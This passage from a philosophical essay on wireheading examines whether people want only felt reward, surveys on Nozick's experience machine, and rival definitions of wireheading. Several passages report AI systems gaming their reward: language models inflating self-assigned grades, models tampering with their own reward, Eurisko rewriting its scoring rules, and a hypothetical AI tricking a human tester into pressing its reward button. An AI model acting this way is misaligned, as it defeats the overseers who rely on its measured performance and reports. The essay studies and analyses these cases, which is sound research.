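The Llama model in the third condition soon earned rewards of about 0.95 on summaries, while the external score for its work was about 0.05. With external rewards, its work scored about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. So more than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive, and tying reward to the grade added roughly 0.37. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.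 The Mistral model inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the sums right.

These models learned to give themselves high marks, but the experiment doesn't show that they were seeking reward. They were trained with one of the simple methods that Turner's note covers. A model trained this way will sometimes give itself a high mark by chance, the mark earns a high reward, and the reward makes high marks more likely. This is the same process as in the example of the cook's accidental press, repeated over 500 rounds. To test whether the models were seeking reward, someone would have to move the reward to a different action, tell the models, and see whether they switched to that action without further training.

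The closest thing to such evidence is a finding by Denison and colleagues (2024), noted in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), that language models trained on tasks with exploitable flaws can go on to tamper with their own reward. These models may have carried a desire for reward into the new situation, or only a general habit of exploiting flaws.

### Agents that can reset their needs

Metoyer's own experiments tested a reward based loosely on hunger. In the main task, an agent in a small grid of rooms had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three "needs", which were to see new things, pick things up and open doors. Each need was a number that started at 0.5 and, in most runs, rose slowly until the agent did something to lower it. The agent's total drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs. The agent earned reward when its drive fell and lost reward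 when it rose.

This reward is capped. Over an episode, the rises and falls in the drive cancel out, so the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so an agent can get at most 0.75 from its needs. Reaching the goal added up to 1 more. Some researchers have hoped that capped rewards like this would be safe, since there is little to gain by exploiting them.

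Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents without this action learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

Metoyer says it is safer to conclude that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper. A reward maximiser would have both pressed the button and reached the goal. On every one of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random. An agent acting at random would press the button on about 14% of its steps, and in two of the four versions of the main task, the trained agents pressed it less often, on about 6% and 10% of steps.

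Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. Even random pressing keeps the needs low and collects nearly all of the capped reward. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, so the agent never learns what led to it. A small penalty for each press was enough to fix the learning failure. In one version, agents learned the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, in 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Agents with no needs at all learned it in 11 of 20 runs, so they did better than agents that could reset their needs without a penalty.

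The experiments covered only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer registered predictions in advance and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed, which is a reason to trust the results more. "Satisfied" in the title means only that three numbers stayed low, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the agents felt anything.

Few people on either side of the debate would have predicted this outcome. Easy reward kept the agents from learning anything better, so they neither pursued reward efficiently nor acquired a goal in the world that could protect them from the button. A person who always has a pleasant distraction to hand may similarly never practise the piano long enough to enjoy it, though this is only an analogy.

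### What applies to people

An agent, including a person, can learn everything it does from reward without aiming at reward. So the claim that human brains learn by reinforcement doesn't establish premise 1 or premise 2. A defender of the universal claim needs evidence about what people aim at when they plan.

The blog post *You misunderstand wireheading* goes further and says that the human brain never tries to work out what will maximise its reward, and that people repeat what earned reward in the past. On this view, someone who has never had an electrode in her brain feels no desire for one, though she would want nothing else once she had tried it. This fits some of the behaviour described in the previous section, such as the rat that kept pulling a chain for food that would now disgust it. But people also plan, often based on what they expect to enjoy. Someone choosing between two films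 she hasn't seen can't rely only on past rewards for watching them.

Unlike the trial-and-error cook, people can also learn from hearsay. Most adults have heard that heroin feels extraordinarily good, and someone who planned only for the next hour's pleasure would seek it out. Most people don't, which is evidence against the crudest version of the claim that all human action is wireheading. It isn't evidence against the version in which people seek pleasure over the long term, because most adults have also heard about the harms of addiction, which would give such people a reason to avoid heroin.

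A machine's reward is a single number that a programmer can locate in memory, and maximising reward means making that number large. People have no single equivalent, because the reward signal can occur without felt reward, as it did in the drug users who worked for doses they couldn't feel. People have always known about pleasure, but nobody had a concept of the signal until neuroscientists discovered it, so nobody before then could have made it a goal. The argument from machines therefore bears on premise 1 only if a planner trained by the signal would come to aim at the feeling in particular, but none of the artificial agents had a feeling to aim at.

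Turner himself thinks that people care about pleasure to some extent. In a footnote he imagines a choice between eating pizza without pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, and he expects most people to choose the pleasure unless they are really hungry. That seems right, and it suggests that people often eat pizza for the feeling. But his example began with friends going out after work, and he doesn't ask how many people would choose the pleasure of their friends' company without the friends.

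## What does refusing the experience machine show?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked something close to this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. While they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brains, they would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience", in a passage quoted in Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*

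Anna might refuse her button because an endless glow sounds dull. That reason doesn't apply to the experience machine, which would give her the whole evening, including the cooking and the laughter, without her ever knowing that her friends weren't there. If she ultimately wants only felt reward, she should accept. Refusing would suggest that she wants something the machine can't supply, such as her friends actually eating well.

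In *The Examined Life* (1989), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick changed the thought experiment to rule out some other reasons for refusing. People now forget that they have entered the machine. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

### What people want and what is good for them

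Philosophers mostly use the machine to argue against *hedonism about well-being*, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Premises 1 and 2 are instead about what people want. If plugging in would have been better for Anna, refusing was a mistake, but her refusal would still be evidence about her motives.

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) defends hedonism about well-being. He grants that refusing the machine shows that people care about more than their experiences, but points out that people also want things that do them no good. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made nearly everyone crave cigarettes for their own sake. Smoking gives these people no pleasure, yet they refuse a cure, and it would be odd to conclude from their refusal that smoking is good for them.

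Silverstein thinks people learn to value contact with reality because deception usually ends in suffering, and then come to value it for its own sake. This resembles the reinforcement hedonism that Garson defends. Silverstein explicitly allows that people want things other than happiness for their own sake, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his argument depends on psychological hedonism. His account therefore implies that life in the machine could be very good for Anna and that premise 1 is false.

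Which refusals count as evidence also depends on whether the question is about motives or well-being. In surveys, some people say they would stay out because they have responsibilities to others, and one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Researchers treat such answers as failures to follow the instructions, since Nozick asked readers to set their obligations aside. That is fair if the question is what would be good for the person choosing. But someone who stays out for the sake of a husband and son, even though the machine would supply every feeling of loving them, is a counterexample to premise 1 if that is their motive.

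### Why people refuse

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Each student read one of seven scenarios and explained their choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) refused.

Many of the people who refused gave reasons that had nothing to do with valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, because these people found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects that Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as a reason to refuse. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as people do in the 1974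 version to choose their next experiences.

Someone who wants only pleasure could refuse for any of these reasons. If we exclude the students who gave them, and the 12% whose explanations were uninformative, about 23 students remain, or 29% of everyone who read the scenario. Premise 1 is about everyone, so even a few of these students could refute it if the reasons they gave were their real ones. Weijers warns, however, that people may decide for reasons they aren't aware of and make up an explanation afterwards.

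Training in philosophy doesn't seem to do much to prevent failures of imagination. Guido Löhr (2018) found them in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who did. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine.

### Waking up in the machine

People may also refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 study by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, apologises, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

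De Brigard gave this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told one group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told the third group nothing about their real lives. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% of the first group and 50% of the second chose to stay in the machine. In a further version, De Brigard told participants only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% stayed.

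De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that they may be avoiding risk, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

We can't conclude much from the prison result, because someone who cares about reality can still prefer a comfortable illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, because if people cared a great deal about reality, more of them should have left for a life that was both real and luxurious.

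But the Monaco result is also a difficulty for premise 1. The students who stayed presumably turned down a more pleasant life for a familiar one. Status quo bias helps philosophers who defend hedonism about well-being, because it suggests that people's judgements about the machine are unreliable. It helps premise 1 only if people prefer the familiar because they expect change to feel bad. Some of the students may have expected that, but the experiment didn't test it.

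The philosopher Basil Smith objected that the groups were small and that leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the students knew. In 2011 he ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries. He stressed that leaving would mean starting their lives over, and 71% chose to stay. Perhaps they were attached to the people in their lives rather than to the status quo. Those people existed only in the program, but losing them would still have been painful.

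### What should Boris do?

De Brigard's scenario makes the machine the familiar option, so status quo bias favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris. About 55% of the 77 students who read this scenario said Boris should choose the machine.

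Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, estimates that clearing up distracting details in Nozick's scenario raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality added another 12.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) concludes that most people don't prefer reality by a wide margin once the scenario is free of such distractions. Even then, about 45% of the students thought Boris should give up a far more enjoyable life for a real one. Anyone who claims that people care only about felt reward has to explain why so many students answered this way.

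The 55% who chose the machine for Boris weren't necessarily hedonists either. Rowland points out that someone can value reality and still think a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. So he gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality for Boris.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a very serious mistake. His defence is that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who were indifferent should also have split about evenly between the two lives.

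Critics also raise the *freebie problem*. When both lives feel the same, a person loses no felt reward by choosing reality, so even a small chance that reality is worth something is reason enough to choose it. This weakens the case that reality makes a life better. It does less to defend premise 2, because someone who wanted only felt reward would have no reason to prefer reality.

The main difficulty with using Boris as evidence about motives is that both researchers asked what would be best *for him*. A woman could think the machine is best for Boris and still refuse it herself because she wants to finish her research or look after her brother.

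### Taking away the friends

Weijers's 2018 experiments come closer to Anna's situation. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine. In the scenario, they had tried the machine before, and life in it was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. They would meet improved versions of their favourite people, but no real people. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept.

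He then gave 101 people the same offer, but added that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own. The participants would never see them again, whatever they chose. This time 68% said they should accept.

The presence of real friends outside apparently made a large difference, even though the machine would provide the experience of better ones. A hedonist can rightly reply that losing those friends made staying out lonelier and less pleasant, but the machine was already far more enjoyable in the first scenario, so someone who wanted only pleasure should have accepted then. A better reply is that people may have felt reassured when everyone they trusted had chosen the machine. Still, 32% refused even though nobody they knew was left outside.

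Weijers also found that, in the first scenario, people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. He tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense if people weigh pleasure against other things, because those with little pleasure in their lives would gain more from the machine.

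### A pill instead of a machine

Someone may want real friends but have no objection to feeling better among them. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested this in a survey, published in 2018, that compared the machine with an *experience pill*, which gives people pleasant experiences while they go on living in the world. The machine was accepted by 29% of respondents and the pill by 53%. According to the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves people's abilities without changing how they perceive reality.

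The experience pill is probably a better test of attitudes to wireheading than the machine because an electrode, like the pill, changes how a person feels without simulating a different life. About half the participants were willing to take the pill, which suggests that many people have no objection to producing pleasure directly as long as they can keep the rest of their lives. If pleasure were all they wanted, the machine should have been about as popular. However, some of the difference may be due to pills being more familiar than tanks and electrodes.

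In 2021, K. Inglis described a future even closer to wireheading, in which machines give every conscious being a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a university in China, thought this was a good future to aim for. But her question was about everyone's future, and a person could reject that future and still choose to use such a machine themselves.

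No one in any of these studies had a real machine to enter. Smith thinks surveys can't reproduce the state of mind of someone facing the actual choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people judge what is good more rationally when they are calm. This seems a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about well-being. Premise 1, though, is about why people act, and a student who ticks "no" in a lecture hall might behave differently in front of a working machine.

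### Refusing because the idea is horrible

A defender of premise 1 can accept that many people would refuse the machine but argue that they refuse for the sake of their feelings. Suppose Anna pictures herself in a tank while her friends wonder where she is. The thought horrifies her, and she says no to make the horror stop.

Nozick answered that a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss. Suppose the horror would last an hour and the bliss forty years. Anna would then be giving up about 350,000 hours of pleasure to avoid one bad hour. People do sometimes make choices a little like this, as when they put off going to the dentist, or long to see another continent but are too frightened to fly. But if Anna cared that much more about the next hour than about the rest of her life, she would hardly have spent an afternoon peeling vegetables for the sake of the evening.

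Taking away the horror would be more revealing. A nervous flyer who wants to see another continent may gladly take a sedative. Suppose Anna could take one that would make her feel happy about plugging in, and she knows she would then do it. If she is only trying to escape the horror, she should take the sedative, since it would end the horror at once and lead to forty years of bliss. If she refuses it *because* she would then plug in, escaping the horror isn't her only aim. These surveys didn't include such a choice, so we don't know how many people would refuse the sedative, but some probably would.

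The defender can add that the thought of taking the sedative horrifies Anna too. Perhaps it does, and perhaps that feeling makes her refuse. But a feeling can cause a choice without being its aim. Anna is now choosing the option she feels better about, even though she expects it to bring her less pleasure. This is Schlick's distinction between a pleasant thought and a thought of pleasure. Premise 1 is about the aim of a choice, and the defender has given up the claim that Anna's aim is future pleasure.

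### Can you be wrong about not wanting to wirehead?

People might also refuse because they don't know what they are missing. In an online debate, Kaj Sotala, a writer on artificial intelligence and psychology, responded to the argument that people who say they don't want wireheading may be mistaken about what they want, because they would be glad of it once they had it. Sotala argued that nobody can be mistaken about what they want. If wireheading would make Anna want more of it, that is an effect of wireheading and doesn't show that she wants it now.

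Another participant rephrased the argument, suggesting that people might want wireheading if they knew how it felt, just as someone might switch to blue ice cream after learning that it tastes best. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he had wanted the best ice cream all along. But if he had wanted the best ice cream *that wasn't blue*, the discovery wouldn't have changed his choice. He thought that people who refuse wireheading similarly want the best possible life, as long as the enjoyment doesn't come from wireheading.

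Such people may already believe that wireheading would feel a thousand times better than anything else. Sotala thought a memory of the feeling would only give them the same information in another form. If the memory also gave them a new craving, it would change their preferences rather than inform them.

Sotala is right that a desire created by wireheading is poor evidence of what somebody wanted beforehand. But people can be wrong about their own desires. A man may think he refuses the machine because he values reality when he is really afraid of being bored, and he might accept if he learned that he wouldn't get bored. Premise 1 implies that people who think they want something for its own sake besides pleasure are mistaken, so its defenders will say that such mistakes are possible.

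A memory might also add something. Someone who has never been in love can believe it is wonderful without having much idea what it is like. Weijers's scenario has the same limitation, because readers who are told they have tried the machine still have to imagine how it felt.

Sotala objected to wireheading mainly because he would just exist and no longer do anything. He said he would mind much less if he could be close to maximally happy and still want to do all kinds of things. So he wasn't objecting to pleasure, even intense pleasure, and learning more about how wireheading feels probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

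One participant called this kind of refusal neurotic and suggested reaching wireheading by small steps. Anna would probably welcome a slight improvement in her mood, and then she might welcome another, until she was one step short of complete wireheading and saw nothing wrong with taking it. This could well happen, but each improvement may also change what she cares about, so her approval at the last step doesn't show that she secretly wanted complete wireheading at the start.

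We could test whether a refusal is uninformed by letting people try wireheading and then asking them again, but that might not settle it. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus kept turning the dial while her life fell apart, and drug users worked for doses they couldn't feel. If Anna tried the current and begged to go back, she might have discovered how good it was, or the current might just have made her want more, so we would also have to ask her how it felt.

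## What separates wireheading from ordinary goal pursuit?

Most people would say that Anna is wireheading if she presses her button but not if she cooks for her friends. They would probably disagree about the experience pill or a large glass of wine before the guests arrive. Several writers have tried to settle such cases with an exact definition. Most had machines in mind, but we can apply their definitions to people too.

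### Whose goal counts?

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that behavior counts as wireheading only relative to some goal. He imagines an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button. The tester should press it only when the AI behaves well, but the AI tricks him into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. Armstrong then supposes that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's designers want him to press the button so that he'll go away. In this case, the same software does exactly what its designers want when it tricks him.

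*Defining AI wireheading* (2019) proposes that an agent wireheads if, instead of working towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures.

His example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It is wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, makes every barometer show a high reading, or builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it wouldn't be wireheading, because it would change the atmosphere and not just the instruments. A school that drills its pupils for an exam usually isn't wireheading either, since teachers would drill them anyway.

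In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch studied how to give an ideal agent a utility function instead of a reward. She also proposed a broader definition of wireheading on the discussion site LessWrong. An agent usually can't calculate how good things really are, so it relies on a substitute calculated from its model of the world. By her definition, the agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits differences between the substitute and the true value, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such differences.

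Armstrong thinks this is too general. It covers nearly every case in which pursuing an imperfect measure goes wrong, which AI researchers already call *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, use that term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true standard. Suppose a man wants to get fit and aims for 10,000 steps a day. Walking on a sprained ankle to reach the target would let the proxy defeat its purpose, whereas strapping the pedometer to his dog would be wireheading in Armstrong's sense.

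When a machine wireheads, it usually fails to achieve its designers' goal. With people, it is less obvious whose goal matters. It could be the person's own, society's, or what evolution selected for. Much of the disagreement about whether people are wireheading comes from judging them against different goals.

### Changing the world or changing the reading

Other definitions concentrate on where an agent interferes. leogao, who writes about AI safety online, separates four things in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*:

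- *Specification gaming*: the agent arranges the world so that it scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend.
- *Input tampering*: the agent feeds false information to the process that works out its reward. Virtual reality is an example.
- *Reward function tampering*: the agent changes that process. leogao's examples include meditation.
- *Wireheading*: the agent changes the reward signal itself, as when a person takes a drug that mimics dopamine.

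By these definitions, Nozick's experience machine isn't wireheading, since it gives false inputs to a brain that otherwise works normally. The dopamine example also fits poorly with the idea of wireheading as bliss, because dopamine carries a reward signal but doesn't seem to produce pleasure. A person could therefore wirehead in this narrow sense without enjoying it.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six places where an agent can interfere with itself: its reward, its observations, its beliefs, and the process that produces each of these. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might find where its memory stores that belief and edit it.

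They tested some of these possibilities in a simulated grid, where an agent earned reward by finding a dispenser. One tile replaced the agent's reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes missed this tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently used it.

The agent in this experiment pursues only reward, whether it goes to the dispenser or to the tile, but Majha and colleagues count only going to the tile as wireheading. Their definition therefore supports a hedonist who denies premise 3, because even an agent that treats everything else as a means to reward can earn reward without wireheading.

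Africa and Ting express the distinction mathematically. Suppose an agent takes action *a*, the world ends up in state *s′*, and the agent then makes an observation *o*, which determines its reward. They call an action task-focused if

P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) = P(*o* | *s′*)

In ordinary goal pursuit, an agent's action affects what it observes only by affecting the world. Once we know the state of the world, also knowing the action doesn't help us predict the observation. An agent wireheads when it exploits an action that affects its observations in some other way.

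They also prove that, under certain conditions, a perfect reward maximiser will always wirehead. Suppose a tampering action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions bring an average of at most *r*, which is less than 1. An agent that tampers at every step always gets the maximum, while one that acts honestly even once loses at least 1 − *r* on average and can never make up the loss, because no reward can exceed 1.

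If we treat Anna's glow as the observation and her friends' evening as the state of the world, her cooking fits the equation reasonably well, because it affects the glow mostly by affecting the evening. Pressing the button does not fit, because she would glow even if her friends had gone home hungry. But Anna's brain is also part of the world, so we can apply the equation only after deciding which part of her does the measuring.

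Changing the measuring part isn't always bad. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may include some desirable changes, such as an agent improving how it collects information. A short-sighted person who puts on glasses changes how she sees the world, but nobody would call that wireheading. Armstrong's definition excludes glasses because it requires that the channel stop measuring what it should.

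### Counterfeit utility

Yampolskiy applies the word "wireheading" to people much more freely. He calls what it produces *counterfeit utility*, by analogy with forged money. A forger gets money, which is supposed to reflect the value of goods and services, without supplying either. His other examples include students who copy assignments, companies that pay for good reviews, and couples who use contraception. He lists heroin and cocaine, but also caffeine and painkillers. He treats books, films and television as ways for people to fool their own reward systems with illusions.

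He thinks all the counterfeiters get a reward without the productive behaviour that should earn it, and so fail to benefit society. He recognises that this objection depends on scarcity. If machines could supply unlimited wealth, he says, people who spent their lives in artificial bliss would no longer burden others, and we would think less badly of them. But people would still call them wireheads. So being unproductive may explain why other people disapprove of wireheading, but it doesn't seem to be what makes something wireheading.

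Two of Yampolskiy's examples come from a real program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries and which could change its own rules. One night it changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making a discovery, then got a perfect record by doing nothing until morning. Another time, a new rule looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had suggested them, which soon gave it a very high rating. In both cases the program changed how it kept score, and we can see what went wrong without knowing anything about evolution or society.

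Tomasik comes closer to using evolution as the standard. He describes wireheading as faking one's reward signals, and points out that an animal more interested in drugs than in food or sex is less likely to pass on its genes. He also reports a friend's suggestion that society is moving towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and birth control. These all satisfy desires that once helped people survive and reproduce but now do so less reliably.

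### Five tests and eight cases

These definitions, together with the popular idea that wireheads can't stop, suggest five tests for whether an act is wireheading:

- *Directness*: very little happens between the act and the good feeling.
- *Evolution*: the act produces the feeling without whatever the feeling evolved to track.
- *Own goals*: the act produces the feeling at the expense of what the person wants, as she now judges it.
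- *Interference*: the act changes whatever turns events into feelings, or gives it false inputs, instead of changing the events.
- *Loss of control*: the person can't stop when she decides to.

In the table, "yes" means an act counts as wireheading by that test. The answers are for typical cases, and some are debatable.

| | Directness | Evolution | Own goals | Interference | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
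| A meal when hungry | No | No | No | No | No |
| A calorie-free sweetener | No | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
| Contraception | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A painkiller for a treated wound | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| A novel | No | Probably | No | Arguably | No |
| Gambling | Partly | Probably | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Heroin | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often |
| An electrode | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |

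The meal counts as ordinary behaviour on every test, while heroin and the electrode look like wireheading on most of them. But on no single test do heroin and the electrode, and nothing else, count as wireheading.

Contraception shows what is wrong with using evolution to define wireheading. A couple who use it get what they wanted, which is sex without pregnancy, so it's hard to see what they have counterfeited. Tomasik himself says that spreading his genes isn't the purpose of his life. It is also hard to know what a feeling evolved to do. If sexual pleasure evolved partly because it kept couples together, contraception may not defeat its function.

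The sweetener is harder to classify. It resembles Armstrong's domes, because it creates the right conditions at the sensor without providing what the sensor is meant to detect. But it fools only a person's sense of taste. As Tomasik notes, an animal with a simple model of sugar can't recognise a convincing substitute, while a person can read the packet. Similarly, someone who cries over a character in a novel knows that nobody has died. The experience machine is different because the person inside it has no way to find out that the experiences aren't real.

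Directness and interference usually go together, but not always. An addict may need days of planning to get heroin, which isn't a short route by most standards. If Anna trained for ten years as a surgeon to make her own electrode, she would still be wireheading when she switched it on. Eating a lump of sugar, by contrast, gives her pleasure within a second and interferes with nothing. So the length of the route seems to matter less than whether it bypasses the things her feelings normally respond to.

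A painkiller clearly interferes with pain, but hardly anyone would object to taking one after a nurse has cleaned and stitched a wound, when the pain is mostly no longer useful. Taking the same tablet for an unexplained stomach ache could be a serious mistake, because it might hide appendicitis. In that case, the person still needs the information the pain provides.

Whether an act conflicts with someone's own goals depends on the person. The electrode that relieved one man's narcolepsy probably served his goals. The woman with the thalamic electrode was clearly acting against hers, since she begged others to limit her access to the dial.

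Whether an act counts as wireheading can also depend on when we ask the person what they want. In a discussion of Armstrong's 2019 essay, one reader suggested that heroin users often know what they are giving up and choose to feel good because that is what they want. He said it feels like getting what you want from the inside. Armstrong replied that at other moments addicts prefer not to have heroin. He said that he was addicted to reading the news, and that he had done things he didn't want to do and had known this before, during and after doing them.

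Tomasik suggests judging a machine's act by the goals it had beforehand, as the paperclip machine did when it refused to edit its memory. Under this rule, Anna couldn't justify the electrode by saying she'll love it afterwards. But people also change for the better in ways they wouldn't have chosen. A man who never wanted children may have a daughter and find he cares about her more than anything, and it would be strange to think less of his new life because he hadn't wanted it before. So a person's earlier goals are a useful check, but they can't always settle whether a change is good.

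### A definition that no action could fail

Anna's dinner doesn't count as wireheading on any of the five tests, and neither does an ordinary meal. So even the evolution test, which covers much of modern life, doesn't make all human action wireheading. Anyone defending the claim that all human action is wireheading needs a definition that includes everything people deliberately do.

*whats wrong with being wirehead* (2013), an essay posted online, argues that readers who say they don't want persistent intense pleasure are lying to themselves, because they want it "by definition". It defines pleasure as the experience of satisfying wants and claims that wanting has no other meaning.

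Even if we accept this definition of pleasure, the conclusion doesn't follow. As Butler and Feinberg pointed out, people can enjoy getting what they want without having wanted it for the enjoyment. The definition also conflicts with the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately.

A bigger problem is that the claim would be true whatever Anna did, even if she smashed the button with a hammer. If we call everything she might do wireheading, we need another word for what the thalamic patient was doing and Anna wasn't.

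### Is it all one scale?

The degree claim doesn't need such a definition. Metal Ivy's *A Disciplined Way To Avoid Addiction* makes a good case for it, describing wireheading as the edge of a spectrum rather than a separate phenomenon. According to the essay, the neurons that an electrode stimulates evolved to make animals crave actions that release dopamine, and the electrode serves that same function more directly than evolution "intended". Fentanyl is a little less direct than an electrode, pornography is less direct still, and ordinary rewarding activities are the least direct.

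The essay allows that something might change in kind at only one point, when craving overpowers self-control, but argues that even this comes in degrees. It repeats the popular belief that the animals in these experiments pressed until they starved, and adds that they could have been more addicted still, since they hadn't died of thirst. That belief is misleading, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because people can obviously have more or less control over a craving.

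The essay is probably right that there is no sharp line between wireheading and ordinary goal pursuit. Armstrong accepts this about his own definition. Building small domes around the barometers is clearly wireheading, while building one dome around the whole planet clearly isn't. But the small domes could grow until they merged, so some cases in between must be ambiguous. He thinks the definition is still useful, and it is, because the cases at either end remain clear.

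One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that although the domes could come in any size, no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized ones. An AI whose goal is high readings will build small domes, because they are enough, and one whose goal is high pressure everywhere will build the big one. So a smooth series of actions can lie between two quite different goals. Anna's options also form a rough scale, from cooking for her friends, to buying a ready-made stew, to hiring actors to praise her cooking, to pressing a button. But only someone who cared mainly about the praise would hire the actors.

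Goals can also be mixed. Anna may care about both her friends and the glow, and she may give more or less weight to each. This supports a version of the degree claim, but it doesn't help a defender of the universal claim, because it implies that people care about things besides the glow.

It's also doubtful that there is only one scale. Metal Ivy ranks everything by directness, but each of the other tests would produce a different order. In the table, a painkiller is more direct than gambling, but gambling is more likely to ruin someone's life. Contraception looks like wireheading by the standard of evolution, but not at all by the standard of interference.

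The essay itself doesn't object to directness alone. It distinguishes people's cravings from their more stable sense of what is good for them, and takes as an axiom that this more stable sense matters. The danger it describes is a new peak of dopamine without a matching peak in what the person really values. This is the own-goals test. So even a writer who thinks wireheading differs from ordinary life only in degree needs to distinguish craving something from valuing it.

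Metal Ivy also claims that moving towards more direct rewards is never worth it, even for a hedonist, because people's happiness soon returns to its old level. Yampolskiy says nearly the opposite, that people don't build up a tolerance to direct stimulation of the pleasure centres as they do to drugs. The evidence described so far doesn't settle this. Olds's rat, which pressed for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate, fits Yampolskiy's view. But pressing measures wanting rather than enjoyment, so the rat might have enjoyed the current less and less.

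### Feelings as evidence

If wireheading interferes with a measure, we should be able to say what people's feelings measure. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, suggest that rewards are evidence about a person's values. They note that people often seem to be wrong about what they value. Someone may say that he thought he wanted something but found it disappointing when he tried it, or that he chased a goal for years before realising that he was following a social script. These remarks are about beliefs, which people revise in response to evidence, and Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is a large part of that evidence.

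Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time. They taste good, so he decides that he likes them. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae, and he changes his mind in disgust. Someone else tells him that they are healthy. Hearing this produces no reward, but he already believes that he values health, so he thinks better of them again. Finally, he reflects that the thought of putting any insect in his mouth automatically disgusts him. He would have felt this disgust whatever his values were, so it is weak evidence of what he values, and he largely disregards it.

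Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*, and a small calculation shows how it applies to wireheading. Suppose Anna has never given a dinner before, and thinks it equally likely that she values such evenings and that she doesn't. Suppose also that a dinner would give her the glow 80% of the time if she does value it and 20% of the time if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the glow = odds before × P(glow | she values it) / P(glow | she doesn't)

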